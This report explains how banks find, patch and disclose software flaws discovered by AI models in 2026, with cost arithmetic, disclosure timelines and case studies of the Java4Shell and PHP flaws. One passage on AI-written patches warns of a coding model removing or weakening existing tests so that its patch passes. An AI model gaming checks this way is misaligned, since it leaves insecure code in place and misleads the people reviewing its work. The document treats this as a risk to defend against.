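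This worry is realistic. Li and colleagues found substantial overlap between the flaws that Codex and Claude Code detected, even though the tools come from rival companies. Slashdot quotes Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, who complained in May about "different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to the Linux documentation, such bugs often reach the security team from several researchers on the same day.

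To make the searches more independent, a bank can combine methods that miss flaws for different reasons, such as a model that reads the source code and human testers who attack the running service. Neither search should use the other's leads. A model that starts from a scanner's results, as in one of the British pipelines, doesn't count as a second independent search.

Very different methods can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If fuzzing finds mostly memory errors and people find mostly missing checks, few flaws will be on both lists. Making a separate estimate for each type of flaw is better if there are enough findings, but a small overlap makes any estimate unstable. If two methods find 60 and 50 flaws with five in common, the estimated total is 600, and one more shared flaw would reduce it to 500.

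Both lists must also go through triage first. False alarms inflate *n*₁ and *n*₂, and unrecognised duplicates make *m* too small. If a bank has only two similar models, it can still compare their lists, but it should treat the result as the minimum number of flaws left to find.

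## Repairing the flaws without breaking the service

Once reviewers confirm a flaw, the bank has to fix it while customers are using the service. The repair can stop payments, so most of the work goes into preventing this.

### From a confirmed flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a bank that uses the hypothetical payment service confirms that a customer with an altered app can repeat a stranger's payment. The bank first has to find the program's *owner*, the person who can order changes to it. Purchased software has two owners, a manager at the bank and a contact at the supplier. If the bank's inventory is out of date, the report of the flaw may sit with a team that stopped managing the program years ago.

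Developers at the supplier write the fix. The one-line ownership check that looked sufficient would block every repeat payment at a branch counter, because the person logged in there is a clerk. A *regression test*, which reruns existing tests after a change to confirm that everything else still works, should catch this. The developers would then have to let authorised clerks through and run the tests again.

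Someone other than the programmer reviews the test results and the other programs affected before approving the change. Staff then install it during a *maintenance window*, an agreed quiet period such as early Sunday morning. If testing ends on a Monday, the repair waits almost a week. Many banks allow only urgent changes around busy dates such as the end of the year.

In a *staged installation*, the new version goes to a few servers or customers first and reaches the rest only if nothing goes wrong. The first stage has to be large enough to reveal a fault. If the service handles two million payments a day and the patch breaks one in 5,000, a first stage with 1% of the traffic should produce about four failures a day, which staff could easily mistake for typing errors. With 10% of the traffic, it should produce about 40.

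The *rollback plan* sets out how to return to the old version. Reinstalling the old program is simple unless the new one has changed the database, for example by storing payments in a format the old program can't read. A rollback also reopens the flaw, so the plan needs to include another safeguard.

Finally, the team retests by repeating the original demonstration on every updated server. It also tries close variations, such as scheduling a payment from a stranger's account, because the programmer may have forgotten the same check elsewhere. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance for network defenders from New Zealand's NCSC, likewise recommends changes that address root causes and whole classes of flaw over one-off fixes.

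The table shows how many working days each step might take for three kinds of software. The numbers are invented.

| Step | The bank's own app | Purchased payment service | Mainframe ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the owner | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Write the fix, or wait for it | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| Regression test | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Approval | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait for a maintenance window | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Staged installation | 2 | 4 | 3 |
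| Retest | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 38 | 45 |

For the bank's own app, writing the fix takes one day out of ten, so a model that wrote it instantly would save at most that day.

The ledger is slow to repair for other reasons. Old programs often have few automatic tests, so a specialist has to work out by hand what an overnight run should produce. Almost everything else in the bank depends on the ledger, so quiet periods are rare. Parts of it may also no longer be supported, and one of Reuters' sources at a major bank said in May that the findings were putting pressure on banks to upgrade such technology.

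With purchased software, the bank mostly waits while the supplier goes through the same steps. The patch may come with unrelated changes, which the bank must also test. In the example, the bank needs another 16 days after the supplier releases the fix. This period, called the patch gap, is more dangerous than the 20 days before it. The bank can't make the supplier write the fix faster, but it can prepare its tests and reserve a maintenance window before the patch arrives.

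### Faster repairs in 2026

By May, some large banks were already patching in days instead of weeks. Two of Reuters' sources said the extra work could force banks to schedule outages more often, though one of them expected banks to keep the disruption small.

The number of patches kept growing. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed a record 1,400 or so security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a bank took an hour to decide whether each fix mattered, it would have needed about one person working full time for the month in 2025 and more than eight in 2026.

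Later evidence shows how much effort went into repairs but gives little indication of their speed. Bank of America had 4,000 people on the work in October, and FIS had moved to monthly security patches by November. British departments had repaired all the critical flaws from the first pilot by 12 June. Ministers had launched the plan behind the pilot less than six months earlier, so the repairs took less than six months, and possibly far less.

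To show progress, a bank could publish the time from confirming a flaw to a successful retest. It should give the slowest cases as well as the median. If it repairs 80 of 100 flaws in three days and leaves the other 20 for six months, the median is three days, even though attackers could still exploit those 20 flaws in the meantime.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November a series of failures in the United States raised the question of whether the repairs had become too hasty. Price and Cooper (2026), in *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*, report that Microsoft's email and other tools failed on Thursday 12 November. The next day flights stopped across the country. On Monday customers of several banks had trouble reaching their accounts or using Zelle, a money transfer service, after a fault at JPMorgan Chase had effects throughout the financial system. On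 Tuesday a network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went offline.

The Washington Sun then reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress what had caused the outages. According to its three unnamed sources, organisations had rushed to fix flaws that AI models had found, and the fixes temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A congressional official told the paper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

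Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the incidents to security upgrades that took longer than planned or hit unexpected problems. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that simultaneous fixes for AI-found flaws could strain systems not built for such rapid change. He called this a preliminary assessment, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that he gave no technical findings and identified no common cause. His spokesperson was more definite, linking botched patches to both the NSA outage and the bank outages, according to Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026).

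The strongest statement came from Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, who said on 24 November that real-time patching in response to AI was causing the recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan is in a position to know what happened at Bank of America, though less so at JPMorgan Chase. A bank also has some interest in giving this explanation, since customers may more readily forgive an outage caused by an effort to protect them.

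Secretary of State Marco Rubio appeared to contradict this. *Rubio insists 'zero evidence' that widespread US tech outages, cyberattacks are linked* (Nava, 2026) quotes him as saying that the incidents were "different in their causation" and that nothing suggested they were related. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and said the fault was "not cyber-related". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blamed a router upgrade, and the NSA blamed scheduled routine maintenance. The fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the Washington Sun's claim misleading because it differs from these explanations. Crosscheck published that rating, in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), six days before Moynihan's remarks.

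The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Rubio ruled out an attack and a shared cause, but declined to speculate when reporters asked about the role of AI. If two organisations under the same pressure installed different faulty patches in the same week, their outages would be unrelated in Rubio's sense. A "software bug" can be in a patch, and routine maintenance often includes patching. JPMorgan's "not cyber-related" may have meant only that nobody had attacked the bank. These readings show only that the private account could be true.

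Microsoft's explanation of its outage is the most detailed, and it suggests that a rushed patch wasn't the cause. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, describes a hidden Windows defect in the gateways that carry traffic to its email service. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft's Teams service had shifted to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the gateways would normally have handled all three. When capacity ran out, the service automatically redistributed traffic. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a system meant to contain the damage also failed.

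EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, a gateway fix contributed to the outage in combination with the Teams change and the lost capacity. But Microsoft had seen no harm from the fix for more than three months after installation began. A few more days of ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the problem, though a test at peak load with some of the servers switched off might have caught it.

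| Outage | Owner's explanation | Evidence that patches for AI-found flaws caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Hidden defect under unusual load | Weak; a fix played a part, but had run for months |
| Flights, 13 November | Router upgrade | Clayton's general remark about security upgrades |
| Banks, 16 November | Software bug at JPMorgan Chase | Moynihan, Warner's spokesperson and unnamed sources |
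| NSA, 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | Warner's spokesperson and unnamed sources |

Patches for AI-found flaws therefore probably contributed to some of the bank outages and perhaps to the NSA's. It is much less clear that haste was the problem. Two experts gave Forlini a plausible mechanism. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Neither said they had examined the failed systems.

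More patches can cause more outages even when each one gets the same care as before. Suppose every patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, independently of the others. A bank that installs ten a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage that month. If it installs 100, the chance is 63%. If less testing raised the risk to 3% per patch, the chance with 100 patches would be 95%. An outsider who saw an outage in a month with 100 patches would therefore learn little about whether the bank had cut its testing.

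### Whether to patch now or test first

For a single patch, the bank can compare the two risks directly. Suppose four more days of testing would cut the chance of a £10 million outage from 3% to 1%. That reduction of two percentage points is worth £200,000 on average. If attackers exploited the flaw in the meantime, it would cost £50 million. With a daily chance of 0.2%, four days of waiting cost:

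4 × 0.2% × £50 million = £400,000

The bank should patch now, because waiting costs twice what it gains. If the daily chance of an attack is only 0.02%, waiting costs £40,000, which is less than it gains, so the bank should test the patch first.

In general, let *d* be the number of extra days, *q* the daily chance of exploitation, *B* the cost of exploitation and *A* the cost of an outage. If testing lowers the chance of an outage from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the bank should test first when:

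(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *A* > *d* × *q* × *B*

In this example the two sides are equal when *q* is 0.1%, so the bank only needs to judge whether *q* is above or below that. It is probably above if the flaw is in a public service and attackers are already using it elsewhere, and probably below if the bank found the flaw in its own internal program and nobody outside has seen the code. The chance can also change overnight when a supplier releases its patch.

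The bank could also test the fix for one, two or three days. The first tests usually cover the most common uses, so they tend to catch the most faults. Suppose the first day lowers the chance of an outage from 3% to 1.8%, which is worth £120,000, and the next three days lower it from 1.8% to 1%, which is worth £80,000. If the daily chance of an attack is 0.2%, each day of waiting costs £100,000. The first day of testing is then worth £20,000 more than it costs, but the next three cost £300,000 and are worth only £80,000, so the bank should install the fix after one day of testing.

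The calculation counts only the bank's own losses, but an outage or break-in can also harm others. JPMorgan's fault affected customers of other institutions, and a break-in can spread through a shared payment network. Adding these wider losses to both *A* and *B* could change the answer in either direction.

Steinhauer compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse. The comparison fits a flaw that attackers are likely to use soon. If the chance of attackers using a flaw is 0.02% a day, an outage at a busy time would do more harm than delaying the repair. Steinhauer expects the number of repairs to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

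### Stopgaps that buy time

The bank can often avoid choosing between an untested patch and an open flaw by first putting a compensating control in place. Four kinds are common, and they differ in how much of the service they interrupt.

A *blocking rule* in a filter rejects requests that look like an attack. For the payment flaw, the ideal rule would reject any request involving an account the customer doesn't own, but the filter may not have data on who owns which account. A cruder rule could reject all repeat payments from the mobile apps and allow those from branches. Rules that match a particular pattern are weaker still, because an attacker can often rewrite the request to avoid the pattern.

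*Segmentation* divides the network so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs. If the bank lets only the branch network reach the faulty function, an outsider with a mobile app can no longer call it. Segmentation doesn't help when the attack uses a connection that the service needs. Segmenting an old network can also take longer than patching the flaw, so it's most useful if the bank did it before anyone found the flaw.

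*Switching off a feature* gives more certainty. If a bank switches off repeat payments, customers have to type in each payment again, which is a nuisance but leaves wages and bills unaffected. Developers can build a switch into each risky feature to make it easy to turn off. Without one, the bank has to change the code and test that change too.

*Isolation* disconnects the whole system. It suits a program that the bank can do without for a while, such as the unsupported page where customers upload loan documents, because staff could take the documents at a branch instead. NCSC also advises keeping administrators' login pages off the internet where possible. Isolating a central ledger would do as much damage as the outage the bank is trying to avoid.

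The table adds stopgaps to the earlier example. The assumptions are that a blocking rule stops 80% of attacks at no cost, and that switching off the feature stops all of them but costs £30,000 a day. Each figure is the average combined cost of an outage and exploitation, plus any cost of the stopgap.

| Choice | Daily chance of exploitation 0.2% | Daily chance of exploitation 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
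| Patch now | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Test for four days, no stopgap | £500,000 | £140,000 |
| Test for four days behind a blocking rule | £180,000 | £108,000 |
| Test for four days with the feature off | £220,000 | £220,000 |

With the rule in place, testing first becomes the cheapest choice even for the more dangerous flaw. Switching off the feature also costs less than patching immediately, but for the less dangerous flaw it costs more than waiting. These results assume that the rule stops 80% of attacks. If it stopped only 40%, testing first would cost £340,000 for the more dangerous flaw, and patching immediately would be cheaper. Before relying on the rule, the bank should therefore try to get attacks past it on a copy of the service.

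A stopgap also needs an owner and an end date. Otherwise a team may remove it during unrelated work, or leave it in place for years because the flaw no longer seems urgent. Attackers may have used the flaw before the stopgap was in place, so the bank should search its logs for signs of this. NCSC goes further and tells organisations to assume that someone will get in and to watch their networks for unusual behaviour.

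### Patches that AI writes

AI can shorten one step of the process, writing the fix. Google's CodeMender, for instance, finds flaws and tries to repair them. Results so far show that models can write many correct patches, but passing the tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found. But in Zhang and colleagues' later trial of a general coding agent, 38% of the repairs that passed the automatic tests were wrong. The trial used open-source programs and an older model, so a bank in December 2026 may see a much lower rate of wrong repairs. The speed at which Claude Security customers patched their code in May doesn't show how many of those patches removed the flaw, or how many broke something else.

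A wrong patch can leave the flaw in place, damage the service, or do both. For the payment flaw, a model might add the ownership check only to the mobile gateway. The demonstration would then fail, but an attacker could still exploit the flaw by reaching the payment service another way. Or the model might add the check everywhere and lock out the branch clerks. It could also introduce a new flaw, as one of the fixes proposed to curl in November would have done.

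If 38 of every 100 patches that pass the tests are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, about eight wrong patches would still reach the next stage along with the 62 correct ones. About one in nine patches at that stage would then be wrong, which is far too many for a payment service, so the bank would still need the later stages of testing and installation.

The bank can improve these odds by changing how it tests. The person or agent that writes the patch shouldn't write all the tests, because a misunderstanding of the program would then appear in both. Testers can keep some attacks and ordinary payments hidden from the model and run them only at the end. At least one hidden test should use a clerk's login, and another should reach the payment service without going through the mobile gateway. A reviewer should also check that the model hasn't removed or weakened an existing test to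 make its patch pass.

Small patches are easier to review than large ones. If a model rewrites 300 lines to add one missing check, the code may be better, but the bank has to test all 300 lines. The bank can instead ask for the smallest change that removes the flaw and leave the tidying for a quieter month. If many programs lack the same check, it may be safer to repair one, watch it in service for a few days, and then have the model apply the same change to the others.

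## Telling suppliers, other banks and the public

A bank can repair a flaw in its own app without anyone outside having to act. If the flaw is in the invented payment service, only the supplier can write the fix, and several dozen other banks have to install it. The bank that found the flaw can put a blocking rule in front of its own copy of the service. The other banks can do the same only if someone tells them about the flaw, but anyone who hears about it could leak it or use it.

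### What attackers learn from a warning

Attackers learn more from a patch than from any other kind of warning, because it shows what the supplier changed. In January 2026 the software company Oracle patched a flaw in its WebLogic products that had the maximum severity score of 10. A decoy server run by the security company CloudSEK recorded widespread attempts to exploit the flaw between 22 January and 3 February, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds maximum-severity Oracle flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. Oracle (2026) says attackers have broken into some customers' systems through flaws it had already patched.

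Now that searching for flaws is cheap, even a warning as vague as "Java has a serious memory flaw" helps attackers by showing them where to look. Calif, the security startup that found the Java flaw of November 2026, took an hour to find it and two more to write a working exploit. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* that the tokens cost less than $200.

Keeping a flaw secret is risky too, because other people are searching the same code with similar models. If the chance that someone else finds the flaw is 0.5% a day (an invented figure), the chance that someone has found it is 11% after 24 days and 36% after 90.

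### Whom to tell, in what order and by when

In coordinated disclosure, the finder and the supplier tell more people as the repair gets closer. The table shows one reasonable order for telling them about a flaw in widely shared code.

| Who hears | When | What they receive | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | At once | The full report, with a demonstration | Nothing |
| Makers of products that contain the same code | When the supplier has confirmed the flaw | The faulty code and the draft patch | Working exploits |
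| Security agencies, and companies that can block attacks for many customers | Days before the patch | The release date and a blocking rule | The faulty code, where possible |
| All customers | With the patch | Affected versions, the patch and a stopgap | How to build an attack |
| The public | When most customers have had time to patch | A technical account | Possibly exploits for particular products |

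Telling more organisations about a flaw protects more systems but also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation told has a 1% chance of leaking it, telling ten gives about a 10% chance of a leak, and telling 50 gives about 39%. The finder should therefore start with organisations that can protect many others, before telling individual banks, which can protect only themselves. For example, a company that filters web traffic for thousands of sites can protect them all with one rule.

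How much detail to give depends on what the recipient has to do. To reserve a maintenance window, a bank needs only the date of the patch and the name of the product. To put a temporary workaround in place, it needs more detail, which can reveal the flaw. For example, an attacker who saw advice to switch off repeat payments from the mobile apps would know almost exactly where to look.

A deadline for publishing a flaw keeps the supplier from putting off a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, generally gives suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that mediates between finders and suppliers, normally publishes after 45 days. These periods date from before AI models could find and exploit a serious flaw in an afternoon. Shorter deadlines would reduce the risk that someone else finds the flaw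 first, but would leave the supplier less time to test the patch.

### The Java flaw of November 2026

Java programs run inside a supporting program called a runtime, and many companies build their runtimes from the same free code, OpenJDK. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) describes a memory error in an OpenJDK routine that converts text into binary data. On servers with certain recent Intel and AMD processors, an outsider with no password might use it to crash a program or take control of the server. Otto's *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (2026) reports that Calif demonstrated a break-in on Keycloak, a widely used login system.

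TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find the Java4Shell flaw and told Oracle, which maintains the main commercial version of Java, in October. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) gives the date as 24 October. That was 12 days before OpenAI released the model to its first customers, so Calif either had early access or found the flaw with another model.

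Some information about the flaw was already public by then. On 9 June a Java user had reported unexplained crashes on GitHub, and on 8 September a developer traced their cause. Anyone who investigated the crash report as a possible attack could have found the flaw months before the patch. Suppliers could have a model check such reports for security flaws as they arrive.

Oracle released its patch on 17 November, 24 days after Calif's report. In the meantime, Calif worked with government agencies in the Five Eyes partnership, and Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped coordinate the fixes. Oracle could repair only its own versions of Java, so it could not have fixed the problem alone. CERT-SE's *Kritisk sårbarhet i Oracle Java* (2026), an advisory from Sweden's incident response team, lists affected versions from Amazon, Microsoft, SAP, Red Hat and others. It adds that products with Java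 built into them may also be vulnerable.

News of the flaw leaked before the patch was ready. The Hacker News' *Oracle to Patch 11 Java Flaws Today* (2026) describes an unconfirmed CVE number, severity score and range of affected versions that were circulating that day. Calif acknowledged the leak and promised to publish technical details only after Oracle's release. In its advance notice, Oracle told customers that the update would fix 11 Java flaws that outsiders could exploit without logging in, but not which parts of Java contained them. South Korea's presidential office held an emergency meeting on the Tuesday, before the patch came out, according to The Korea Times' *Governments warn Java flaw leaves computer systems open to hackers* (2026). Java accounted for 72% of programming language use in the country's public sector systems in a government survey last year.

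CISA published an alert within hours of the patch. It told organisations to look for Java inside other suppliers' products too, and to start with systems open to the internet. Eclipse Temurin, another version of Java, was not patched until 18 November, and Cisco and Red Hat were among the companies still working on fixes a day later. The Hacker News' *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Flaw* (2026) links to notices about the flaw from 25 companies and projects.

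Calif published code that triggers the memory error but held back its exploits for particular products until users had time to upgrade. Attackers began probing within two days, but *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reports no confirmed successful attacks at that point. CrowdSec, which collects attack data from its customers' servers, had still seen no mass exploitation by 29 November. The coordination probably helped, but the flaw was also hard to exploit because attackers needed a server with the right processor and had to tailor the attack to each product.

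Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck thinks the response was out of proportion. In *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938* (2026), she describes thousands of organisations scrambling over a flaw with "high drama, and comparatively low exploitability", and says that teasing flaws in advance looks more like marketing than risk analysis. She accepts that the flaw is real and that attackers could exploit it with a lot of work. Her objection matters for banks because an emergency patch gets less testing, and staff who have rushed to respond to several exaggerated warnings may act more slowly on the next one.

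### The PHP flaws a month earlier

The October case went worse. It involved PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and Calif had developed working exploits for two flaws in it. One of the flaws had come up in a security audit in 2024, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. PHP's security team decides by consensus, and its members couldn't agree on a fix, partly because some options would have broken existing programs. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled repeatedly. An outside review by AI companies in August 2026 made the problem urgent.

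The team had reason to put the flaw aside in 2024, but a stronger model can find a way to exploit a flaw that looked harmless, even if the code hasn't changed. Ranking flaws by whether anyone can exploit them today misses this risk. Banks have the same problem with the minor findings in their own backlogs and should have them checked again when a much better model appears.

*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the PHP flaws leaked one day before the planned disclosure. On 20 October PHP's maintainers published an urgent notice asking users to prepare, and they released the patches the next day. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments shut down their sites in the meantime. The internet company Cloudflare saw attacks emerging and released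 temporary protections for some customers.

Secrecy had probably failed before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches. The attacker may have heard about the flaws or found them independently.

| | PHP | Java |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of the problem | Security audit in 2024 | Public crash report, 9 June 2026 |
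| Serious warning to the developers | August 2026 | 24 October 2026 |
| Patch | 21 October | 17 November |
| First known attack attempts | Four days before the patch | Within two days after it |
| Outcome | Hundreds of sites offline; mass hacking largely averted | No mass exploitation by 29 November |

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judges that the PHP patches largely prevented a wave of website hacks. The warning therefore worked, but for a day everyone knew about the flaws and nobody could install a fix. A ministry can take an information page offline for a day, but a bank can't do that with its payment service, so banks have more to lose than most organisations when a warning comes out before the patch.

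A warning is also more useful to organisations that have prepared for it. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day of the PHP patches working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. A bank with a current list of the components in its software could have found out within minutes whether it used PHP.

### What Glasswing partners could tell other banks

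For the first six weeks of Project Glasswing, a nondisclosure agreement prevented members from freely sharing Mythos Preview's findings outside the programme. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic lifted this restriction in May, allowing members to share findings with regulators, other companies in their industry, open-source maintainers, and the public.

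Confidentiality made some sense in April, when almost all the flaws were still unpatched and a member that told its whole industry about one would have put everyone at risk. But the restriction meant that a bank could know about a flaw in a shared product while smaller competitors using that product could not prepare. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, made this argument in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. He wanted large organisations with access to be free to warn smaller ones that run the same systems. He released the letter on 18 May, the day the change became public, but Anthropic had told its partners about the change in the preceding days, so the letter can't have been the only cause. Gottheimer also asked OpenAI to let the members of its restricted programme share what they found.

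The change allowed JPMorganChase to warn community and regional banks but did not require it to. There seems to be no public record of what JPMorganChase or any other partner has passed on. A large bank has reasons to hold back. A warning about a supplier's product may breach the bank's contract with that supplier, and a warning about the bank's own systems reveals where they were weak.

Small banks also can't do much with only a description of a flaw. If JPMorganChase had found the payment flaw and told every customer of the service about the missing check, most couldn't have repaired it. They would have needed to know which versions were affected, when the patch would arrive, and how to block the attack until then. The supplier is usually best placed to tell them. The monthly patches FIS now sends to the institutions it serves may therefore have helped small banks more than any warning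 from another bank.

### The financial sector's own channel

Banks already had a body for passing on warnings that a supplier can't or won't send. Financial firms set up the non-profit Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999. Members report attacks, suspicious addresses and vulnerabilities, and can ask the centre not to name them. Its analysts combine the reports and send alerts to the other members.

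Such alerts normally carry a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, an international labelling scheme. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly. Amber information may go to others in the same organisation and, unless the label says otherwise, to clients who need it to protect themselves. Green information may go to the wider community, and information marked clear may go to anyone. In the payment example, a few large banks might learn of the flaw through a red message while the supplier writes the fix. All the affected members could then receive a blocking rule in an amber alert, and an alert marked clear could accompany the patch.

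The labels depend on trust, since they can't stop a recipient from forwarding a message. A broad amber alert about an unpatched flaw could reach thousands of people, which makes a leak much more likely than if only ten people received it. FS-ISAC is therefore better suited to sending out stopgaps and urgent patches than to holding details of many unpatched flaws. The number of AI findings that have passed through it since April isn't public.

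### Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse

FS-ISAC covers only the financial industry, but a flaw in Java affects every industry. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to collect reports of vulnerabilities from many industries and help get the flaws fixed. Its legal basis is an executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June, according to PYMNTS's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026). Gold Eagle brings together the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments, open-source software partners and operators of critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary, so a bank can choose whether to submit a finding.

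The government promises to use frontier models to find, verify and rank vulnerabilities, to reduce duplicate scanning, and to send organisations information they can use for repairs. In July it said Gold Eagle was already collecting reports, coordinating checks and helping to install patches. For a bank, the main attraction would be learning earlier about flaws in its suppliers' software.

Aldasoro and colleagues see a case for coordinated scanning of shared software, which a clearinghouse could arrange. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the government act as a clearinghouse that sets priorities. It also recommends measures beyond those in the order, including money from Congress for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

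Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Experience with other sweeps supports both judgements. Finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, so a clearinghouse that finds more of them adds to the queue for repairs. But ranking flaws well would save time for every maintainer and bank that now has to do it alone.

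Companies may also hesitate to submit their most serious findings. A central store of unpatched flaws would be a very valuable target for foreign spies. The Defense Department also includes the NSA, which has used undisclosed flaws to collect intelligence abroad, so a bank may want an assurance that Gold Eagle will send its report to the supplier promptly and won't hold it back for intelligence use. The promise to reduce duplicate scanning also needs care, because comparing two independent searches of the same code helps to estimate how many flaws both missed.

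By early December the government seemed to have published no figures on how many reports Gold Eagle had received or how many repairs had followed them. The Java flaw would have been an obvious test for Gold Eagle. TechSpot's account of the coordination mentions the Five Eyes agencies and four technology companies but not Gold Eagle, and the public alert came from CISA, which is part of Homeland Security. Gold Eagle may have helped behind the scenes, but without figures banks have little evidence that sending it their findings would get flaws fixed faster.

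### The public catalogues fall behind

After disclosure, most organisations learn about a flaw through public catalogues. The US National Vulnerability Database normally adds a severity score and a list of affected products to the flaw's CVE entry. A bank's software can then check that list against the bank's inventory. The database already had a large backlog in 2024, so it was poorly prepared for the surge of 2026.

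CVE numbers give a rough idea of how many flaws are being reported. One of the PHP flaws is CVE-2026-109618 and the Java flaw is CVE-2026-114938, whereas the CVE list gained fewer than 50,000 entries in 2025. The numbers overstate the count because organisations reserve them in blocks and leave some unused. Suppliers' updates have also been very large. Oracle listed 481 new patches in April, 1,449 in July and 943 in August, and its November update covered 652 flaws.

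The Java case shows how the catalogues can mislead a bank that relies on them. On 17 November, when governments were already meeting about the flaw, its CVE entry was still blank. Its severity was also disputed, with Calif giving it 9.2 under the newest version of the scoring system and Oracle giving it 8.1 under an older one. A bank that rushes out patches only for flaws that score 9 or more would have treated it as an emergency under Calif's score but not under Oracle's.

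CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws avoids much of the noise, but it can be late. The Stack's *CISA spots Oracle bug exploitation seven months after patch* (2026) reports that CISA added the WebLogic flaw on 24 August, seven months after both the patch and the attacks on CloudSEK's decoy, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. An attack on a decoy doesn't prove that anyone has broken into a real system, which may explain some of the delay. The Java flaw was still missing from the catalogue on 27 November, ten days after CISA had told everyone to patch it immediately. A bank that relied on the catalogue alone would have missed that warning, so banks should also follow their suppliers' notices and check them against their inventories on the day they appear.

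## What financial supervisors demand and test

A bank can miss a supplier's notice or leave a patch uninstalled for months without outsiders knowing. Supervisors have four main ways to find out. They can demand an *action plan*, in which the bank sets out what it will improve and by when. In an *on-site examination*, officials visit the bank, check its records and question its staff. A *threat-led penetration test* is a supervised mock attack on the bank's live systems, modelled on real attackers. In a *stress test of recovery*, supervisors assess how the bank would restore its services after a successful attack.

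### What each instrument can show

Suppose the invented payment service still lacks its ownership check, and nobody has noticed.

| Instrument | What the supervisor sees | What it could reveal about the payment flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Action plan | The bank's promises, with dates and staff | Whether the bank intends to look for flaws in suppliers' software |
| On-site examination | Records, interviews and a sample of past repairs | Whether the bank knows who owns the service and how fast it patches |
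| Threat-led penetration test | A mock attack on the live service | The flaw itself, if the testers happen to try that route |
| Stress test of recovery | The bank's answers or a rehearsal | How long payments would stop after an attack |

Action plans take little of the supervisor's time, and the supervisor can request them from every bank at once. But each bank writes its own plan, so the plan shows only what the bank intends to do.

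Examiners can often check whether a bank keeps its promises by taking a sample. If a bank installs 10% of its urgent patches late, a random sample of 50 has a 99% chance of including at least one late patch. Sampling is nearly useless for finding one missing line among several million lines of code, so examiners concentrate on how the bank handles flaws.

A mock attack shows whether an intruder could get past a bank's software, staff and alarms together, but the testers need only one route. If the bank has 300 serious flaws and the testers use four of them, repairing those four leaves the other 296 in place.

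A stress test of recovery doesn't examine how an attacker would get in, so its results don't go out of date when someone finds a new flaw.

None of these is a code sweep, which the bank runs itself to list as many flaws as possible. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives source code reviews "where feasible" as an example of a suitable test, but leaves the bank to carry them out. A supervisor could judge a sweep by the share of planted flaws it found. The EU's financial authorities didn't ask for this figure in their main letters and statements of summer 2026.

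### The ECB's letter to the largest banks

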